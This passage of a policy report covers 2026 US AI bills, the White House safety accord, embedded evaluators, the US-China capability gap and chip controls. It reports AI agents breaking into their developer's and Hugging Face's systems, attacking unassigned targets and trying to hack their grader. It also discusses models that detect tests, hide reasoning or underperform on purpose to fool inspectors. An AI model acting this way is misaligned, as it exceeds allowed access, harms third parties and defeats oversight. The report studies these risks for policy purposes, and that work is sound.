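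That judgement looks right for the July bill. A very large developer would have to pay an evaluator and give it access to internal records, but it could train and release models without waiting unless someone found an imminent danger. It is harder to predict how much the other two bills would reduce the US lead. MONITOR's effect depends on how quickly officials decide, and SAFE AI's on how CAISI uses its power to limit the growth of capabilities. If CAISI set a strict limit while China had none, the United States could lose its lead even if every model passed its safety tests.

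Maloy makes a different argument for SAFE AI, that it would give companies clear rules. A known standard with a known deadline might indeed burden them less than that summer's informal system did.

OpenAI has changed its position more than once since it asked for licensing in 2023. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". This general call for standards does not commit the company to any of the three bills.

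### Prospects in Congress

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). SAFE AI is still a discussion draft, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Obernolte has not formally signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

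Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress under Democratic control. That should help, since most of the sponsors are Democrats. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) already sets out six principles from Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, for a law on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI. But President Trump could veto any bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, so the sponsors will need many Republicans besides Maloy.

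Schiff wrote in September that Congress should require independent monitors inside every AI company, not only those that volunteer (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Until Congress acts, outside evaluators get access only through agreements with the companies or pressure from the White House.

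## The White House accord and evaluators inside the companies

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump and promised, among other things, to let outsiders check their safety controls. Auditors and embedded evaluators work while a company continues to train and sell models, so their checks delay a release only if they find a problem and someone decides to act on it. In an ordinary pre-release review, by contrast, a finished model waits while someone tests it.

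### The four layers of the accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Reports from December name SpaceX, another Musk company, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control. It gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some dates with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

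| Layer | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems | A roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
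| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the staff and auditors above, and make sure the company fixes any problems | Aims to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei calls the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treats the job as done (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

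The deadlines are also loose. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and its auditors must be in place a month before those standards are. At first, the auditors may therefore have little to check except the company's existing safety framework. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies only "will aim to" hold the board meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A company could therefore meet every deadline without ever completing an audit.

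### The break-ins that made outside checks urgent

The accord's wording about hacking follows incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face. METR investigated and published its account in late August. Amodei, citing that investigation, describes a swarm of agents behaving like a "fanatically devoted collective". They attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed, and they tried to hack the grader that scored their performance.

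Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries about a swarm with the same aims but greater abilities. He thinks that within six to twelve months, such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The case for outside evaluators rests more on how OpenAI's staff handled the warning signs than on that forecast. They saw traffic in May that they did not understand until July. Basu also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacking began. An outside evaluator might have missed the traffic too, but could have raised the ignored warnings with the board or in public.

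Testing the finished model would not have helped with the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the incident arose much earlier in development, whereas outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such a test also cannot show whether a company's monitors cover all of its internal use. Apollo Research wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the dates of the incident support it.

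### What evaluators can see at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI announced four pilot agreements on 16 November. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the terms of the METR arrangement. Сизов (2026) summarises the update in Ukrainian in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. OpenAI's terms differ between assessors, so the table gives examples.

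| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with continuing access | Apollo Research has six people for four months; Transluce has six weeks |
| What they see | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo Research can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved |
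| Money | Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Control over reports | Anthropic cannot block a report but can require redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions and delays |

Each assessor at OpenAI has its own subject. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the stage of training that rewards good results, and can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research is asking whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce is checking how well OpenAI's own tests catch behaviour such as deception. Goodfire studies how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

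In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews with staff matter because they show outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

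The limits on conversations could keep a serious warning from the public. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. The public would therefore learn nothing from Transluce about the models that most worry many of OpenAI's employees. The full report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so directors should hear about any danger Transluce finds.

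Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible organisations, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which is plausible because the accord calls for an independent auditor or evaluator without specifying what they may see.

Anthropic's arrangement has already produced findings awkward for the company. METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning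 threshold for automated research.

The public can't check much of the evaluators' reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

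METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. In October, Anthropic had said it could redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models. The assessment may have run under different terms, but a reader of the October announcement would have expected to see more of the evidence.

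### What bank examiners have that evaluators lack

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the way regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. These examiners read internal records and question staff throughout the year. If they find an unsafe practice, their agency can order the bank to correct it and fine the bank if it refuses.

METR can't order Anthropic to correct anything. Suppose its staff found that a monitoring system missed a tenth of the agents it was meant to watch. They could tell the company and publish the finding, but Anthropic would decide whether to fix the system and whether to keep using the agents in the meantime. Under the accord, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes such problems, but the committee is part of the company, and no outsider can overrule it.

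Evaluators such as METR do have one advantage over bank examiners because they can publish their findings, which examiners normally have to keep confidential. Anthropic had an obvious reason to care about bad publicity while it was preparing to sell shares. METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research led to new calls for regulation. But publicity works best against problems that outsiders can understand, and redactions weaken it.

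*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from the job if it were held to the standards for accountants.

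A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, which answers part of the criticism. The November findings suggest that social ties did not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic in public. But Anthropic invited METR in, and no law stops the company from ending the arrangement, perhaps just when a finding would do the most damage.

### Private auditors with a government licence

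Dean Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional would make the checks harder to refuse. A federal agency or council would license private auditors, much as governments license accountants. Ball prefers private auditors to government inspectors because they could pay experts far more than the civil service does and obtain computing power quickly. Foreign governments might also trust them more than an agency that answers to an American president, which could reduce the number of separate inspections American companies face abroad.

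Different auditors could specialise in different areas, such as cyberattacks or how companies use AI to build its successors. Certification could be voluntary. The government could encourage it by protecting certified companies from some lawsuits, or by buying models only from them. Ball also expects large corporate customers and insurers to avoid companies without a certificate. An auditor could then put pressure on a developer by withholding a certificate, even without the power to give orders.

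The main risk is capture, where an overseer comes to serve the companies it oversees. Accountants can survive losing a client, but there are very few frontier developers. An auditor with five equal-paying clients would lose a fifth of its income if one left. A valuable certificate would increase this risk, because a company with more to lose would press its auditor harder.

Companies can also hire an auditor's staff, as Karpf warned, or buy the auditor. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused because it thought it could do more good independently. But another firm might accept such an offer, or soften its reports in the hope of receiving one.

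Ball expects auditors to learn quickly inside the companies. He thinks auditors or a government agency might eventually write the safety standards, and he is neutral about which. If auditors wrote them, an auditor captured by the companies it audits could weaken the rules for the whole industry. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, also discloses ties to Fathom.

The government could reduce the danger by choosing each company's auditor and paying it from a levy on all developers. No company could then dismiss a strict auditor or reward a lenient one with more work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. These protections are useful, but OpenAI, the company being assessed, sets them.

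### What tests can't yet establish

Even an honest auditor with full access needs reliable methods. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. An accountant can check a company's reported profit against its records and agreed rules. AI companies rarely make such precise claims about safety, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training has taught the model to do well on that kind of test.

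Cotra therefore wants companies to share the evidence itself, so that other researchers can examine it and work out better standards. Anthropic's redactions in November show how hard this will be, since the evidence METR found most useful was also what Anthropic most wanted to keep from competitors.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which Apollo Research lists among the three main limitations of testing only the final version of a model. If a model considered the possibility that it was being tested in 90 per cent of 500 tests, only 50 tests would show how it behaved without raising that possibility. Such suspicion does not prove that the model changed its behaviour, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how the model behaves in real work.

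Embedded evaluators can partly avoid this problem because they can study records of models doing real work inside the company. The plan in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) includes examining whether models try to undermine controls during internal use and whether the reasoning behind such attempts would be detectable. If a model can hide that reasoning, even a complete record of its work may not reveal what it was trying to do.

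Access is therefore necessary but not enough. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

### The cost in time and secrecy

Embedded evaluation takes very little of a developer's time. Suppose 20 of a company's 2,000 researchers each spent a tenth of their time answering evaluators' questions. The company would lose 0.1 per cent of its research time, or about nine hours of progress a year. Ten times that loss would still be under four days, far less than the 30 days that the June executive order allows for a government review. Evaluators who found a problem early might save the company time, because a fault is usually easier to fix before other systems have been built on top of it.

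Acting on the findings can take much longer. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the summer's incidents. But the dangerous behaviour caused that delay, and a company that never looked for it would save time only until something went wrong.

The risk of leaks is the more serious drawback. An evaluator who can judge a company's training methods also knows things competitors want to know, such as how much computing power a technique needs. If another American company learned them, the first company might lose its advantage but America's research lead would be unaffected, whereas a leak to a Chinese developer could shorten that lead.

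This makes evaluators attractive targets. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and ran up large charges. In May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

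METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so one successful attack on it might expose secrets from two of America's leading developers. The companies reduce this risk by having evaluators work on site with company equipment, which keeps the most sensitive material off the evaluators' own systems. Letting companies redact reports broadly also protects secrets, but it removes public evidence, which is the evaluators' main source of influence. A better compromise would be to let a government agency with secure facilities read the full reports, since it could act on findings that the companies cannot safely publish.

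## China: the size of the lead, the chip controls and China's own rules

Most arguments against slowing American developers, whether by a pause, a licence or a limit on growth, assume that China would then overtake them. How soon that could happen depends on how far behind Chinese developers are and on how well they would do without American models to copy.

### How far behind China is

Finke's estimate of a seven-month lead comes from Epoch AI, which combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago an American model first beat it. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. For example, no Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, so the gap reached 14 months. Between 2023 and 2025, the shortest gap was four months and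 the average was seven.

The measured gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April, so the gap stood at about eight months. The scores are also uncertain. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145, with a plausible range of 140 to 153, which includes both o3, at 147, and the much newer GPT-5.2, at 152. The three-year average is therefore more reliable than the figure for any one month.

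Estimates from 2026 disagree about the size of the US lead. Stanford's annual AI Index found a gap of only 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small gap in scores can still take a long time to close. For example, if the best score rises by 5 per cent a year, 2.7 per cent is more than six months of progress.

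Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. The comparison covers open-weight models from every country, but the best of them are mostly Chinese, so by this measure China's lag has probably been about four months too. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model, about eight months behind the leading American models, and that the model did worse in private tests than DeepSeek's own report suggested. Developers can train a model towards well-known public tests, so private tests may show the gap more accurately. But CAISI is part of the American government, which often says that America is ahead.

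Then in July, a week after GPT-5.6 opened to the public, the Beijing company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 tests Moonshot chose, Kimi K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Kimi K3 came third in an independent ranking, behind those two models.

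All these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can use. Anthropic and OpenAI have much stronger models in house, so the American research lead may be longer than they show, unless Chinese companies are also holding back stronger models. The measured lead can also shrink when a government delays an American release, even if research continues as before.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the lead at four to eight months, which fits most of this evidence. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if America stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms Americans discovered. By that estimate, Chinese developers working alone would move at a third to two thirds of their usual speed. Scher and colleagues think China might catch up in about six months, which leaves less room for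 such a slowdown.

China would probably overtake the United States if American developers stopped frontier AI research for a year or more. That risk is a much weaker argument against rules that delay research by a few weeks. If a rule set American developers back by one month a year, and Chinese developers lost no time, a seven-month lead would last seven years.

### What seven months is worth

METR measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. At that rate, a model seven months behind would be 1.9 doublings behind and would manage tasks about a quarter as long.

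| Lag behind the best American model | Doublings | Difference in task length | Task length if the leader manages 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.1 | 2.2 times | 12.5 hours |
| 7 months | 1.9 | 3.8 times | 7 hours |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.7 times | 6 hours |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 10 times | 3 hours |

The table is only an illustration, since METR's tasks are mostly software tasks and the table assumes that Chinese models improve along the same curve as American ones. The seven-month average comes from 2023 to 2025, while the doubling time is from late 2026. A model that can do tasks four times as long may not be four times as useful, since companies can often split a long job into shorter ones.

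The table does show why opponents of regulation worry about small delays. When progress speeds up, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in ability. If AI systems also do more of the research, the country with better models may improve them faster, and a short delay at the wrong moment could set it back by more than the delay itself. Faster progress also makes it more dangerous to use a lead carelessly, because developers have less time to understand each model before they build the next.

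### The gap in computing power

America's lead in computing power is larger and easier to see. In the count of 500 large AI systems described earlier, the United States had about five times China's share. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) finds that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

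China is only months behind the United States despite having much less computing power, partly because algorithms keep improving. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third every year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in about two years. Chinese developers catch up much faster than that, which suggests that they also gain a lot from copying or use their chips more efficiently. A leading American company also uses much of its computing power to serve customers and run experiments that fail, some of which a follower can skip.

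### Slowing the follower instead of the leader

Some policies aim to protect America's lead without slowing its researchers. They keep chips, model weights or model outputs away from Chinese developers.

Since October 2022, the Commerce Department has required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the best chip that Chinese companies can now buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, a tier below Nvidia's newest products (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A company that can't buy a chip may still be able to rent one, and in November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by using data centres in other countries.

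Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China.
- They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Many American-owned buyers are exempt but sellers must report the transactions.
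- Chip factories have fewer ways to show that a chip they make for an unapproved designer falls outside the controls.

There is good evidence that the supply of chips constrains Chinese AI developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The difference between the Huawei site and Colossus 2 suggests that China can't yet make up the shortage with its own chips, although it has plenty of electricity. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work.

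Smugglers still get chips past the controls, however. Grunewald and Fist estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, but that Nvidia itself had followed the rules (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*).

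The controls also give China a reason to replace American chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while China built up its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". In December DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is only partial independence, because answering users is easier to move to new chips than training a frontier model, but it frees DeepSeek's other chips for training.

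After four years of chip controls, Chinese models are still only months behind American models. The controls have failed to keep China far from the frontier, but they may be one reason it has not taken the lead. They take little of American researchers' time. The burden falls mainly on Nvidia, which loses sales, and on foreign customers, who have to wait for licences.

### Stolen weights and copied answers

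Chip controls do little good if a rival can steal a finished model. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would take up 2.8 terabytes, which a thief could copy in just over six hours over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a company limited outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights to one megabit per second, copying them would take about 260 days. A busy service would need a higher limit, but text answers are small compared with weights, so a limit can slow a thief a lot without stopping the service.

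Other defences include giving fewer employees access to the weights and keeping them encrypted. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report, describes five levels of security, and only the highest is meant to stop the most capable states when a theft is a top priority for them. AI Futures Project writes that American companies are far from able to withstand such states. If so, China might steal a much more powerful AI soon after an American company raced to build it. Security work can protect the lead as well as safety, even if it delays a training run.

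Distillation is harder to stop, because it uses the answers that a company sells. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Developers can check customers' identities, look for accounts that ask similar questions in bulk, and hide the reasoning behind a model's answers. But even if such measures had stopped 99 per cent of those exchanges, more than 160,000 would still have got through. Some distillation has needed only 1,000 examples, although copying a model's full range of abilities would take many more.

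A company could also keep its best model to itself, or sell access only to customers it has checked. Either choice would make American models less widely used abroad.

### China's registration rules

China already regulates generative AI, in one respect more strictly than the United States. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They require providers to pass a security assessment and register before offering the Chinese public a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this covers the main chatbots.

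The provider first tests its own model and then applies to its provincial internet regulator, which passes the application to the national one, the Cyberspace Administration of China. A technical document from February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, sets out what the tests should include. The provider needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025.

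These numbers are checkable, and American officials did not publish any like them in the summer of 2026. But the tests mostly cover politically forbidden content, discrimination, and violations of privacy and other rights, so a model could pass them and still be very good at hacking.

Since September 2025, China has required services to put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content and hidden labels in the files. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which a national standards committee issued in 2024, covers catastrophic risks more directly. Its September 2025 update discusses loss of human control, help with weapons and the risks of open models. The framework is voluntary guidance and doesn't require companies to pass a test.

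### Whether the rules slowed Chinese developers

Registration delayed some products, especially at first. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until 31 August, two weeks after the new rules took effect. An employee of a company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times that its model failed the first time without a clear reason and that the whole process took months (*China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, 2024). Companies in Washington's informal review made a similar complaint two years later.

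The system then became more routine, and by the end of 2024, 302 services had registered, 238 of them that year. Chinese developers still narrowed the gap with America under these rules, from 14 months in May 2024 to about eight at the end of 2025, though they might have narrowed it further without them.

One reason is that the measures exempt research, development and internal use that do not involve a service for the Chinese public. A company can therefore keep training while it waits for approval. The exemption protects the company's research, but it leaves internal models uncovered, as a release licence in America would.

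China's experience weakens the claim that approval before release must ruin a country's AI industry, but it is not a close match for a frontier licence. Checking a chatbot's answers is easier than judging whether a model could escape control. Chinese developers could also make up lost time by learning from American models, whereas a country in the lead has no one ahead of it to learn from.

### What Moonshot gave up

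Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro provides a rare measurement of how much a safety decision reduces a model's capability. To limit misuse, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

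Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those, or about a sixth of the improvement. The removal also doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5 per cent to 19. The one-sixth figure is more useful for judging the danger, since the new model was still far better at hacking than the old one. General skill at programming and reasoning also helps with hacking, which probably explains why.

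The method suits open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch off an outside filter but can't easily restore knowledge that the model never learned. A determined user could still train the model on hacking material. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, 12 days after the first release.

Moonshot does not seem to have lost its position because of the safety measure. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). That ranking does not show how much better the model would have been at ordinary programming with the missing material. Still, the example is evidence against the assumption that Chinese companies will always refuse to give up capability for safety. But one such step may achieve little, because a model that scores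 81 per cent could still help many attackers.

### The incident channel

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the US and China would set up a protocol on AI safety. He said the US could hold such talks because it was "in the lead", according to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). On 20 September he proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), both governments kept chip controls out of those talks.

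During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the countries agreed to the channel and to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the White House statement uses "super intelligence" where China's uses "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirms both points. The governments also agreed to speed up work on communication in military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). But the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

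The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. OpenAI said that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government system for Medicare statistics during internal training and evaluation. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might think America had attacked them. A quick message could explain that no person had ordered the break-in.

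According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), by mid-November the governments had not made public who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after a warning. A government also can't report an incident it hasn't heard about. A hotline would have been no use in the weeks before OpenAI understood its own agents' break-ins. Domestic rules on reporting incidents would therefore make the channel more useful.

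The agenda has since widened a little. On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep humans in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen later that month, and Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved. At the meeting Xi called for cooperation on AI safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could hold the technology back, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

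### What a wider agreement would need to verify

A hotline needs no inspections, because neither side gives anything up by answering it. But under an agreement to limit frontier models, each country would want proof that the other had slowed down too, because a secret training run might decide who leads.

The AI Futures Project thinks that auditors inside companies would be enough to enforce American limits, but that an agreement with China would need stronger checks. A state can tamper with its own data centres or build new ones in secret, and it has far more resources than a company. The table lists the main things each side would need to know.

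| Question | How inspectors might answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the other country's AI chips? | Check factories, sales records and data centres | Smuggled chips and secret sites |
| Are the chips training a new model or serving an existing one? | Install devices that monitor data traffic, or alter the machines so that they can only serve models | Preventing tampering while protecting users' data |
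| How capable are the newest internal models? | Test them with evaluators that both countries accept | A developer could train its model to do badly on purpose |
| How much are AI systems speeding up research? | Read internal records and interview staff | Inspectors would learn valuable methods |

Network traffic between chips can reveal training because thousands of chips working on one large model constantly exchange updates. Chips running a finished model for users can work in much smaller groups. Inspectors might need only to measure how much data moved and where, without reading it.

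The first question may be the hardest. If the middle estimate for 2024 is right, the chips smuggled that year alone could fill more than 8,000 groups of 16, roughly the largest group that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would leave unmonitored. Once Huawei supplies most of China's chips, American sales records will be much less informative, so inspectors will need access to Chinese factories.

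Verification also affects how quickly a country could leave the agreement. Finke bases the recommended four months' notice on the fastest builders, who have finished a frontier data centre in about four months. Signatories would have roughly that long to respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. Four months would be too long if construction became faster or a country had a hidden stock of chips. Some researchers have suggested that countries could hold digital keys to each other's AI data centres and withhold them after a violation. Finke assumes that no such system exists yet, so the main penalty for cheating would be damage to a country's reputation.

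States that feared nuclear war set a precedent for intrusive checks when they accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Finke expects governments to give up more sovereignty if they believe more strongly in the danger. America and China could start with something smaller. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even those.

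The monitoring equipment also takes time to develop. AI Futures Project warns that if countries agreed to a halt before it was ready, they might have to shut down most of their AI chips to convince each other that nobody was training AI models. Countries could start building and testing the equipment now, without agreeing to any limit. But they would also have to discuss who owns which chips, the subject that Washington and Beijing left out of their talks in September.

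## Proposals to slow down without stopping

In their July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of frontier companies asked for the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Four months later, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what pacing would mean in practice. Opponents could therefore misrepresent what its supporters wanted, and supporters could promise benefits that might never arrive.

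The AI Futures Project had offered an answer about a week after the letter. It described four measures, which it called tentative, that the American government could impose on American companies: a temporary halt, compute floors, a lag on the models used for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The government would start with the simplest and move towards rules that work better but are harder to run.

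### A temporary halt

Under a halt, companies would stop making frontier models more capable, including models they use only internally. The government could require them to use their computing power only to serve existing models to outside customers. Chips not needed for this would have to stay idle, so auditors would not need to judge the purpose of any research.

During the halt, companies could still collect data for later training runs and keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. They would quickly recover some of the lost progress once the halt ended.

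In this form, the rule also stops safety research that needs chips, which makes it stricter than the pause in the 2023 open letter. The project would like to reserve some computing power for safety research, but auditors would then have to distinguish it from capabilities research (work that makes models more capable). The project therefore treats the halt as a temporary measure until better rules are ready.

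### Compute floors

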